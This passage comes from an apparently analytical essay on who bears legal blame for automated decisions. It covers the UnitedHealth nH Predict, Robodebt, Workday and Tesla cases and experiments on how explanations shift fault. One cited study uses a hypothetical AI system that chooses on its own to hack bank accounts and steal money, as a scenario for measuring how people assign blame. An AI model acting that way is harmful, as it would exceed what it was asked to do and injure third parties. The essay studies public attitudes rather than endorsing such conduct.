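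Federal Medicare law blocked most of the plaintiffs' claims against UnitedHealth. Judge John Tunheim let two proceed, both based on the insurance contract. UnitedHealth's documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide their insurance claims, so the main question is whether they did. People posting about the case have alleged that the AI had a 90 percent error rate, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. For these two claims, the error rate matters less than who made the decisions, because letting even an accurate program decide would break a promise that a physician would.

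UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict decides anything. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two groups of staff. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve coverage but can't deny it. They use the program to plan for patients' discharge and to help set when they will review whether a stay should continue. If a coordinator can't tell whether a stay is medically necessary, one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, reviews the file and decides under Medicare's criteria, without relying on the program.

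Even on this account, the program could affect when a patient loses coverage, because coverage can end at a review. If nH Predict estimated 17 days for a patient, an explanation of that estimate wouldn't show whether the medical director read her file carefully or just approved the date. To find that out, the plaintiffs need to know how the company trained, paid and supervised its staff.

A magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, gave them much of this. U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), dated 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on:

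- how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to supplant physicians' decisions
- any savings on this type of care that the company projected when it bought naviHealth
- how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about such care
- what its internal AI Review Board did to oversee the program
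- government investigations into its use of the program.

UnitedHealth must also name the people who designed and approved nH Predict, the members of the review board, and the staff who took part in decisions to end coverage for 300 members of the proposed class. The company had objected that naming all such staff would mean identifying thousands of people.

Elkins refused to order production of the "data, rules, source code, and medical guidelines" behind nH Predict because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. UnitedHealth had argued that the plaintiffs could learn the program's inputs, and how staff used its output, from documents the company was already producing. By February it had produced more than 5,500 of those documents, totaling nearly 55,000 pages.

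Elkins thought the model mattered, since she ordered the production of documents on how it works. But she thought its code was irrelevant to these claims, which concern who made the decisions. The plaintiffs would have had a much better argument for seeing the model's data and rules if they had sued because it underestimated how long some group of patients needed to recover.

Elkins also rejected UnitedHealth's attempt to limit the documents to the period after July 2019, when it began using nH Predict for its own plans. Changes in training, incentives and denials at that time could be circumstantial evidence of what the program was for. She cited a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. A comparison of this kind also revealed the effect of the benefits agency's lower threshold,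 which couldn't be seen in any single claimant's score. But UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time as the program, so the increase doesn't establish that the program caused the denials. The records on incentives and training may help separate the program's effect from that of the staff and procedures.

The test for discovery is easier to meet than the test for winning. The plaintiffs had to show that the documents were relevant and that producing them would be proportionate to the case. Elkins expressly postponed deciding whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

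If UnitedHealth's new defense succeeds, the plaintiffs could lose their damages without any court deciding who or what ended their coverage. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the use of nH Predict made members overpay for their insurance. UnitedHealth responded by asking to rely on the filed rate doctrine, which prevents courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), Elkins allowed the defense on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts.

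### A formula anyone could understand

The Lokken plaintiffs are still trying to establish what people at the company intended and knew. An Australian case shows that evidence of intent and knowledge can add a lot, even when nobody disputes how a system works.

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The scheme divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 to get a fortnightly average, then compared that average with the earnings she had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight. Explaining a difference often meant finding payslips that were several years old. If she couldn't explain it, the agency could treat the average as her real income and demand repayment.

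Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Her annual income was 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would make it look as if she had hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits.

Finding this mistake took no expertise, and one sentence would have fully explained the calculation. The legal problem was just as simple, because benefits depended on what people actually earned in each fortnight, and an average is not evidence of that. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that it could not validly base her debt on averaged income.

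A class action on behalf of several hundred thousand people followed. In a settlement, the government agreed to refund the money it had collected, drop the remaining debts and pay a further A$112 million. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021, he called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". But he saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy.

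A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, then examined what officials had known. Its 2023 report, by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that using averages in this way was inconsistent with the law. An early briefing to the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, indicated that the law would have to change, but the proposal that later went to Cabinet stated that it would not. Holmes found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, which he denies. She also described how a department received a law firm's advice in 2018 that the scheme was unlawful and left it in draft.

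The victims' lawyers used the commission's evidence to reopen the case. They now alleged misfeasance in public office, a tort that requires that an official knew he was acting unlawfully or was reckless about it. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the earlier compensation.

The formula was the same in 2025 as in 2021, but there was new evidence about the people who adopted it and kept using it. A settlement is an agreement, so it doesn't prove that those officials committed the tort, and the government may have had other reasons to pay. But further analysis of the formula seems unlikely to have had the same effect as the new evidence.

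Robodebt is an easy case for people who would rather judge the organization, because its formula was simple. Lawyers still had to understand the averaging before they could say that it broke the law. If the government had used a neural network trained on old debt cases, the lawyers might have needed experts to discover that it was doing something similar.

### When the supplier is the defendant

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday, which sells applicant-screening tools to employers. Every employer turned him down, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Chang (2026) sets out the legal theory behind such a suit in *Algorithm as Agent*. US employment discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer, so a company that takes over part of an employer's hiring can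 itself be liable.

The agent in this theory is Workday, a legal person that can make agreements, which avoids the difficulty with calling the software an agent. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin accepted the theory as a basis for letting the case proceed. As she read the complaint, Workday's software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than just applying criteria that employers had set. She contrasted this with a spreadsheet program, whose maker wouldn't become an employer's agent because the employer used it to sort workers by date of birth and remove everyone over 40.

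An agent normally acts under the control of the party it works for, but an employer can't inspect Workday's proprietary rules. Chang argues that the employer still has enough control, because it can switch a feature off, audit the results, overrule a recommendation or end the contract. The legal test is whether the employer has the right to control the agent's work, even if it seldom uses that right.

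Products that only make recommendations are harder to classify. Chang would treat the supplier as an agent if recruiters almost always follow the recommendations, and as the maker of a tool if recruiters treat them as one consideration among several. An explanation of an applicant's score can't show how much recruiters rely on the recommendations. The relevant evidence, most of it in employers' records, is how often recruiters overrule the software, how quickly rejections go out, and whether applicants with low scores ever get interviews. Chang also suggests looking at suppliers' own advertising, because a promise to cut the time recruiters spend on screening is evidence of how much screening the product does.

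Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let those based on disparate impact proceed. Under this doctrine, a hiring practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody meant it to. The plaintiffs therefore need scores and outcomes for many applicants, to compare people by race, age and disability, but they don't need to know why the software gave Mobley a low score.

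According to Chang, Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications. Judge Lin provisionally let people aged 40 and over join the age claim because Mobley had made a substantial allegation of a "unified policy" of using Workday's recommendations to sort and screen applicants (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). But the plaintiffs had trouble getting the data.

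### Tests that belong to the lawyers

Workday had tested its tools for bias, and the plaintiffs asked for the test data, the code and the results. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused their request on 29 May 2026. Favro reports in *AI Governance* that Beeler thought the tests had "probative value", even if they weren't the best evidence of disparate impact. But she held that attorney-client privilege, which lets people keep their communications with their lawyers secret, protected everything the plaintiffs had asked for.

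Privilege normally covers what a client and a lawyer tell each other, not the underlying facts. The plaintiffs argued that test code written by data scientists is not a conversation with a lawyer. As Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains, the raw data behind a statistical analysis isn't privileged, but a lawyer's choices about what to include and how to analyze it can be, because they may reveal the lawyer's thinking about the case. Beeler relied on this distinction. Workday's in-house counsel had sworn that its lawyers selected the data, that they ran the tests to give legal advice, and that only people who needed the material for that purpose could see it. Workday had also never submitted the results to a regulator.

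The plaintiffs replied that Workday had given up its privilege by mentioning the tests in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler disagreed because Workday had disclosed only that the tests existed, and had done so outside the lawsuit. She also accepted that the testing was for legal advice and not for business, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. On 24 June Judge Lin called the decision "well-reasoned" and left it in place.

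The ruling has a limit that helps the plaintiffs. If Workday tells a jury that its tests found no bias, it risks losing the privilege and having to hand over the data.

There is a reasonable argument for protecting such tests from disclosure, because a company that had to give every unfavorable result to its opponents might choose not to test, and then nobody would find the bias. But this protection also means that a company can learn from its lawyers that a tool disadvantages older applicants and keep selling it, while the applicants can't prove that it knew. The first Robodebt settlement lacked evidence of that kind of knowledge. The Australian inquiry could hear the government's legal advice in public, but a plaintiff usually can't get the other side's legal advice.

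Defense lawyers Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests, and the law firm Houston Harbaugh recommends keeping these tests separate from any that regulations require. A company that followed this advice could have one set of results for regulators and another, possibly more revealing, that no court would see.

### Data that the supplier doesn't control

Raw data isn't privileged, so the plaintiffs could in principle run their own tests. They asked Workday for its customers' applicant data, but Beeler refused this request too. A party to a US lawsuit only has to produce what is in its "possession, custody, or control". CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) attributes the ruling almost entirely to the wording of Workday's contracts, under which customers own their data. Workday had no legal right to demand the data from its customers, and a customer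 could go to court to stop Workday from disclosing it.

The plaintiffs had also sent subpoenas to third parties, some of which replied that the plaintiffs should get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged both sides to reach an agreement.

The plaintiffs did get Workday's filings with two federal agencies about its own workforce. Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so Beeler thought the filings were relevant to whether Workday knew of possible disparities. They are a weak substitute for what the plaintiffs asked for. The standard report, the EEO-1, counts a company's employees by race, sex and type of job, but it doesn't record their ages or include the people the company turned down.

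Workday has since defended itself by pointing to gaps in the evidence. On 10 November 2026 it asked Judge Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also opposed letting the plaintiffs represent everyone affected, describing itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". In its brief, Workday points out that two companies built the three disputed features using different training data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

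This objection is partly fair. If one employer ignores the scores and another rejects everyone below a cutoff, the software didn't affect their applicants in the same way, and a single trial may not suit them all. But most of the records that would show how each employer used the scores belong to the employers. When an applicant sues the supplier, it responds that the employers made the decisions, and an employer that is sued may say that only the supplier knows how the scores were produced.

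The same thing could happen to the benefits claimant. Suppose the agency rents a fraud model from a software company instead of using its own formula. The agency has her file, its threshold and the score, while the company has the model, its tests and the record of which version was running that day. If she asks the agency why she scored 0.55, it may not know. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will place the duty to explain on the deployer, here the agency, which can describe how it used the score but will depend on its supplier for much of the rest.

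CDF Labor Law advises employers to negotiate rights to their own scoring data and bias test results before they sign a contract, and to settle what the supplier must do if someone sues. The people who most need the records have no say in these contracts, but employers have a reason to follow the advice, because the firm also warns that a court or regulator may infer disparate impact from missing records. The presumptions in the EU's new product liability law put similar pressure on developers, though mainly in cases of physical harm.

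### Data recovered from a crashed car

In the cases discussed so far, evidence about the model was unavailable, unnecessary or easy to get. But in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs had to fight for technical data, and the data seems to have mattered a good deal. Although the case concerned a car and its driver rather than a refused benefit or job, the jury had to decide how to divide fault between a developer and the person using its system.

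In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing next to the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla argued that the crash was entirely McGee's fault. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and he wasn't watching the road. McGee admitted that he had been careless. Without more evidence, a jury could easily have blamed the crash on a distracted driver, much as prosecutors did with the Uber crash in Tempe.

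Tesla cars record data around the time of a crash, and the plaintiffs wanted the recording from this crash. For years Tesla said it could not find the recording. According to the Washington Post, an expert working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from a computer chip in the wrecked car. The car had sent the recording to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash. Tesla acknowledged mistakes in handling the data but denied hiding it. The plaintiffs used the recording to argue that the car's sensors had detected the obstacle ahead but that Autopilot failed to warn McGee or prevent the crash.

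In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent at fault and McGee 67 percent, and set compensation at $129 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla owed only its own share, about $43 million, so each percentage point of fault cost it $1.29 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which brought its total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

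Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can know how much the recovered data contributed. The jury also heard how Tesla had promoted Autopilot, and that the company had chosen to let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. This evidence probably mattered more for the punitive damages, which are meant to punish especially bad conduct. The recording was more relevant to whether the system was defective and whether McGee's carelessness was the whole cause.

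The plaintiffs also had an advantage the benefits claimant would lack, because some of the evidence was inside the wrecked car, where their own expert could look for it. If the only copy had been on Tesla's servers, they would have had to rely on the company to find it.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

| Case | Evidence the plaintiffs wanted | What they got | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
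| Lokken | Design goals, savings, incentives, oversight, source code | An order for most of it, but not the code | Undecided |
| Robodebt | Proof of what officials knew | Legal advice and testimony, through a public inquiry | Two settlements, the second much larger |
| Mobley | Bias tests and customers' applicant data | From the May 2026 ruling, only workforce filings | Undecided |
| Benavides | Crash data | A recording that their expert recovered | Tesla 33 percent at fault |

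Four cases are too few to generalize about what courts will do, especially since two are undecided. But the differences between them follow fairly closely from what the plaintiffs had to prove.

Evidence about the model is likely to be decisive when the complaint is about what the model does, as in a defect claim against a software company for delivering a rule that doesn't match its own manual. Dividing fault between a developer and a user can also require evidence about the model, as it did in Benavides. Disparate impact claims need the model's outputs for many people.

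This evidence is not quite what researchers in explainable AI produce. The Mobley plaintiffs asked for test results and applicant data, and the most useful technical evidence in Benavides was a recording of what the car detected and did. A feature attribution for a single decision would have been little use in either case. It might be more useful in a case of intentional discrimination against one person, where the central issue is the reason for the decision, but even there, rerunning the model with only the applicant's race changed would give better evidence.

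Courts rely on organizational evidence to decide cases about what people promised, what the law allowed them to do, and what they knew. They usually decide negligence cases this way too, because they have to compare the organization's precautions with those a careful one would have taken. An organization can be at fault in all these ways even when its model works exactly as its designers intended.

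A lawyer may therefore be able to choose a claim partly by the evidence it requires. Chang notes that lawyers suing another hiring-software company, Eightfold, avoided the agency theory and relied on credit reporting laws. Where those laws apply, they entitle people to see and dispute reports about themselves. If the benefits agency had promised in writing that a caseworker would read every file before stopping anyone's payments, the claimant could prove her case with its staffing records, without seeing the formula. If she instead argued that the rule penalized people from her ethnic group because they move house more often, she would need the scores of thousands of other claimants, which the agency might say belong to someone else.

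## Whether explanations change whom people blame

The jury in the Benavides case divided fault between Tesla and a driver without giving reasons. Other jurors, voters and newspaper readers make similar judgments. The argument that explanations shift blame from organizations to models and affected people is partly a prediction about how these people will assign blame, and psychologists and lawyers have tested parts of that prediction in experiments.

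### An applicant called Taylor

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports the most direct test. In the first of its three experiments, 209 people in the United States read about Taylor, a woman who applies for a job as a software developer. The company lets an AI system decide whom to hire, and the system rejects her. Some participants read a rejection email that gave no reason. Others read one saying that the system had rejected her "because you do not have the necessary experience", and the rest read one saying that it had rejected her "because you are a woman". All participants then rated how much blame the system, its developer and the company deserved, from 0 (none) to 6 (extreme).

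| Average blame | No reason | Lacks experience | Is a woman | Variation due to the email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 3.25 | 2.68 | 3.18 | 1% (could be chance) |
| Developer | 3.51 | 3.78 | 5.25 | 17% |
| Company (deployer) | 3.91 | 3.90 | 5.07 | 8% |

Participants rated the system as having explained its decision better when it gave the ordinary explanation, which suggests they noticed it. But they blamed the company almost exactly as much as when the system gave no reason. They blamed the system slightly less, which is the opposite of the prediction, although the difference could be due to chance. The discriminatory explanation made people blame the developer and the company much more, but it did not make them blame the system more.

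An experiment with 209 people could easily miss a modest effect, but the other two were larger, with 406 and 538 participants. In these, Taylor is in a hospital emergency room, where an AI system classifies her as non-critical. After an eight-hour wait, she either gets medication or dies. The explanation was that she had no pre-existing conditions, that she was a woman, or, in some versions of the last experiment, that she was African American. Again, the ordinary explanation, about pre-existing conditions, had no clear effect on blame for anyone. When the published averages from all three experiments are combined, the ordinary explanation lowered blame for the deployer by about 0.05 points, and a drop of more than about 0.3 points would be hard to reconcile with the data. So explanations this simple probably have little effect.

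The outcome mattered more to the hospital. In the second experiment, its average blame was 4.40 when Taylor lived and 5.16 when she died.

The results also cast doubt on the idea that people who blame a model blame the humans less. Across the three experiments, participants who justified their ratings by pointing to the machine's role blamed it about 1.8 points more than other participants did. They also blamed the developer about 0.3 points more, and blamed the deployer about as much as the others did. These are correlations, and people who dislike AI may blame everyone connected with it. But if blame for the machine replaced blame for its developer, we would expect these participants to have blamed the developer less than the others did.

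An organization might still use a false explanation to hide the real reason for a decision. Suppose the company's system rejected Taylor because she was a woman, and the company told her that she lacked experience. Based on the averages in the table, the false explanation would lower the company's blame by 1.17 points compared with the truth. Saying nothing would lower it by about as much. A false explanation might help the company more than silence if people already suspected discrimination, but the experiments didn't test this.

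The experiments also didn't measure how much participants blamed Taylor herself. This is a serious gap, because an email about her lack of experience might well make people think the rejection was her own fault. The emails also left out what would have got her the job, so the experiments can't show whether a counterfactual explanation makes the affected person seem to have been in control.

Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds (2006) did find an effect in an earlier study of robots, which Lima and colleagues cite. People blamed a robot's users less when the robot explained why it had made a mistake. This is fair if the explanation shows that the users couldn't have prevented the mistake. The technicians who operated the Therac-25, for example, deserved less blame for that reason.

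### Fault that a model cannot bear

In Taylor's experiments, people could blame everyone heavily at once. A jury that divides fault by percentage can't do that, because the shares have to add up to 100. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what happens to the model's share when the law doesn't allow fault to be assigned to it. Their results show where blame may go if people have already put some of it on the model, but they can't show that an explanation moves blame, because the study did not vary explanations.

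The 199 participants, all in the United States, each judged two of four invented cases. They divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it, and the system itself. About 36 percent assigned some fault to the system in at least one case. All participants then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and they divided the fault again among the victim, the company, and the user.

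In one case, an editor gives an author's confidential manuscript to an AI system, which leaks it. Three participants started with the same division and ended with very different ones:

| | Victim (author) | Deployer | User (editor) | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant P167, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant P099, afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
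| Participant P033, afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Nguyen and colleagues measure "blame leakage" in two ways. Absolute leakage compares each answer with one in which the deployer takes over the system's whole share. If *a* is the share first assigned to the system and Δ is the increase in the deployer's share, then

$$L_{\text{abs}}=a-\Delta$$

P167 gave all 15 points to the deployer, so the leakage was 0. P099 gave 7 of the 15 points to the deployer, 2 to the author and 6 to the editor, so the leakage was 8 points. P033 reduced the deployer's share by 10 points, so the leakage was 15 − (−10) = 25 points.

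The other measure, proportional leakage, is milder. It divides each original share by the 85 percent that didn't go to the system, on the assumption that the remaining parties should keep their relative shares. The deployer's 40 percent becomes 40/0.85, or about 47 percent, the author's share becomes about 12 percent and the editor's about 41 percent. P099 entered exactly these shares, so by this measure nothing leaked. P033 gave the deployer 17 points less than its proportional share. About 13 of those points went to the author and 4 to the editor.

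Participants had assigned fault to the system in 97 of the judgments analyzed. By the absolute measure, some of that fault shifted to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97. For the proportional measure, the researchers left out two judgments that had given the system all of the fault, because there were no other shares to scale up. By that measure, fault shifted to the victim or the user in 26 of the remaining 95.

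The absolute measure is right only if the deployer should answer for everything its system does, much as an employer answers for its employees under vicarious liability. Nguyen and colleagues discuss reasons for that view but don't commit to it, and P099 thought the people and the company involved should share responsibility. US courts and statutes often use the proportional method when one of the parties at fault can't pay. So 71 of 97 is the relevant figure for readers who already think the deployer should pay, but 26 of 95 is better evidence that removing the model changed people's view of the other parties.

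Even the lower figure includes leakage to the user. In these cases the deployer is the company offering the AI system, and the user is whoever gives it a task. When a benefits agency uses a supplier's model to stop payments, the agency is in some ways more like the user than the deployer. Fault that moved from the model to the user would then fall on the agency, where many people think it belongs. The worrying cases are the 13 of 95 judgments in which, by the proportional measure, fault moved to the victim.

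This could matter a lot to that victim. Suppose the author loses $100,000 and each party, including him, bears only its own share. Under P167's division, the deployer would pay $55,000 and the author would bear $10,000 of the loss himself. Under P033's, the deployer would pay $30,000 and the author would bear $25,000. In a state that bars recovery by any victim who was partly at fault, the author would get nothing under either division.

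It is hard to know how much of the shift in blame came from excluding the model. Every participant completed the same steps in the same order, and no comparison group divided the fault a second time without the new instruction. Some people may have changed their minds even without that instruction. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed at least 100 studies on the same recruitment website, so they weren't typical jurors.

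### Looking like an agent

If explanations make people blame a model because it seems like an agent, people who see more of a mind in AI should blame it more. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found that they do. But Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak relationship between how much fault people assigned to the system and how much they thought the AI systems they used every day could plan or feel. The correlations were 0.12 and 0.11, and both could be due to chance. Perhaps people judged the system in the case differently from the ones they used every day.

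Blame seems to depend more on what a model does than on whether people think it has a mind. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants about an AI system that steals money by hacking bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the system's at 47. When the user had only asked for money and the system had chosen to hack, the user's blame fell to 50 and the system's rose to 74. The ratings barely changed further when the system also chose the goal.

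Some of that fall was justified, because asking for money is not as bad as ordering a theft. But an organization could try to get the same effect by attributing people's choices to its model. The benefits agency could write that "the system determined" that the claimant's payments should stop, even though its managers had set the threshold and removed the caseworker's check. None of these experiments tested whether such wording has that effect.

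Carro and Lagnado also found that people saw the user, but not the system, as less of a cause when the story included the system's developer. People can only assign responsibility to parties they have heard about. In Taylor's emergency room scenario, participants who mentioned the hospital or the developer when justifying their blame of the machine also blamed the hospital more than other participants did (5.07 against 4.62 in the second experiment). Participants chose whether to mention the hospital or developer, so this doesn't prove that an explanation naming them would have the same effect, but the idea is worth testing.

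### Doctors who overrule a model

None of the parties in Taylor's story is an employee with the power to overrule the system. Most research on people with that power is about doctors, whose patients can sue them for a mistake.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist. In every version of one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, compared with half when an AI system had also missed the bleeding and nearly three-quarters when the system had found it.

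Some participants also learned how often the system was wrong when it reported no bleed. This reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third when both the radiologist and the system had missed the bleed. An error rate describes a model's general performance and doesn't explain a particular output, but this is the clearest evidence that telling jurors about a model can change whom they hold liable. Participants judged only the radiologist, however, so we can't tell whether they would have blamed the hospital, the developer or nobody instead.

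Blame also depends on how the employee used the model. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a March 2026 study by some of the same researchers, with 282 mock jurors. In both versions of the case, an AI system correctly flagged a scan as abnormal, and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. Nearly 75 percent of participants thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist looked at the scan only after seeing the flag, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

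Yet a hospital can tell its radiologists how many times to read a scan. If it has them read each scan only once to save time, a radiologist who misses something is more likely to be blamed. Elish worried about this kind of outcome. An explanation of why the system flagged the scan wouldn't show jurors who chose the procedure.

Following a model's advice may also reduce a doctor's risk of being held liable. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 laypeople in the United States, 1,358 laypeople in Germany and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system had recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how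 reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

The average ratings from the American participants were:

| Dose the patient received | The system had recommended it | The doctor had overruled the system |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Whichever dose the doctor chose, the rating was 0.42 points higher if the system had recommended it. In all three groups, a doctor who rejected a standard recommendation got a lower rating than one who accepted it. When the recommendation was nonstandard, doctors got similar ratings whether they accepted or rejected it, apparently because they had to go against either the system or standard practice. An earlier American study by Kevin Tobia and colleagues found the same pattern.

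The system gave none of these doctors an explanation, but its output alone changed how people judged them. A caseworker at the benefits agency who expected to be judged the same way might let a doubtful decision to stop benefits go through, because a mistake would look more reasonable if it agreed with the formula than if it went against it.

### How confident the model was

People who might take the blame themselves see responsibility somewhat differently. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe drugs, three-quarters of them physicians. They read four short scenarios in which an AI agent prescribes a new drug and the patient has a serious reaction. For each scenario, they rated how responsible the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient were, from 0 to 5.

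In two scenarios, the agent acted without telling the clinician how confident it was or asking for a review. In the other two, it reported its confidence and passed the case to the clinician, who agreed with the prescription and recorded why. The agent was confident in one scenario of each pair and not in the other.

When nobody reviewed the agent's mistaken prescription, respondents gave the AI company 0.29 points more responsibility if the agent had been confident than if it had been unsure. When a clinician had reviewed the prescription and agreed with it, respondents gave the clinician 0.16 points less responsibility if the agent had been confident.

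These shifts are small, and LaRocco and colleagues treat both comparisons as exploratory. Every respondent also rated all four scenarios, which may have encouraged them to look for differences. A confidence level doesn't show why the agent chose the drug, so this isn't a test of explanations either.

On average, respondents held organizations more responsible than individuals in all four scenarios. The gap was smallest when a clinician approved the prescription despite the agent's uncertainty. But the average for individuals combines the ratings of the clinician and the patient. Respondents always held the patient least responsible, so this average is lower than the clinician's own rating.

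The patient's low rating is more informative. The patient had agreed to the agent's use, but the clinicians didn't think this made the patient responsible for the harm. They might judge someone differently if an explanation suggested that she had caused the result.

The survey can't show whether a review makes the clinician more responsible because the clinician learned something from it, had a chance to stop the prescription, or approved it, since all three changed together. The respondents, who mostly came from one university hospital system, also had a personal interest in where liability falls. One wrote that if providers take on the liability, "they should be compensated."

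### A narrower claim and a better test

The evidence suggests that what an explanation mentions can change whom people blame, so an organization that chooses the explanation can avoid some of the blame that a fuller one would bring. Experiments give little support to the broader claim that giving reasons moves blame from an organization to its model. In Taylor's case, the content of the explanation made a large difference, but its mere presence made almost none. The medical experiments suggest that an employee is especially likely to be blamed if people hear what the model found but not how often it is wrong or who designed the work.

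This version is still partly a guess, because most of the studies had people recruited online read a few paragraphs of text. Participants didn't hear witnesses or cross-examination, or have to persuade other jurors. The explanations in Taylor's case were one sentence long. A feature attribution or a page of fluent reasons from a language model might affect people differently.

A better test could use the benefits claimant whose score was 0.55. Everyone would read the same account of her lost payments, and then one of four letters from the agency:

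- a letter with no explanation
- "Had you not had irregular income reports, you would have kept your payments."
- "Had you not moved, you would have kept your payments."
- "Had we kept our old threshold, you would have kept your payments."

All three explanations are true, so any difference in blame would come from the agency's choice of which one to give. Participants would rate the blame due to the claimant, the formula, the caseworkers, the agency's managers and the software supplier separately, then divide 100% of the fault among those who can legally bear it. Comparing the ratings with the percentages would show whether participants blame the agency less or give it a smaller share only because they blame someone else more. Some participants could also be told that a caseworker had approved the stop, with either two minutes or an hour to read the file. If the caseworker was blamed equally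 in both cases, that would support Elish's worry.

The experiment would need roughly 450 people per letter to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 0.3 points, if ratings varied about as much as they did for the organizations in Taylor's case. Some participants should also deliberate in groups after hearing a lawyer question the agency's expert, because a lawyer could point out what the letter left out.

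If people blamed the agency less after the letter about income than after no explanation, explanations would be shifting blame away from it. If the letter about income had the same effect as no explanation, and only the letter about the threshold made people blame the agency more, the problem would be what organizations leave out, and a rule requiring them to mention their own choices might fix much of it.

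## How organizations use explanations to protect themselves

The benefits agency might explain the claimant's score so that she can challenge it, or so that it has something to show a judge. The letter could be identical in both cases, so it can't prove the agency's motive on its own. It is easier to observe what organizations do when a law requires them to disclose something, and what regulators and courts then accept. Each needs its own evidence, because an organization can try to protect itself and fail. Dun & Bradstreet, for example, told CK little more than that certain data received "equal weighting", and she still won in court.

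### Paperwork that stands in for the duty

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination but left employers to work out how to comply. Many wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal opportunity offices and set up grievance procedures. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that some of these measures reduced discrimination while others, which she called symbolic compliance, mainly made the employer look law-abiding. Personnel managers, lawyers and eventually judges came to regard the measures as what the law required, so employers had helped to decide the meaning of a law that was supposed to regulate them.

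Edelman and her colleagues tested the last step in a 2011 paper, using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They looked for judges who inferred that an employer had treated people fairly from the existence of a policy or procedure, without asking whether it worked. Judges did this more often over the period. The study is good evidence that paperwork can protect an organization in court, although it concerns personnel procedures, not AI. It doesn't show that the judges decided wrongly, since an employer with a grievance procedure may well discriminate less than one without.

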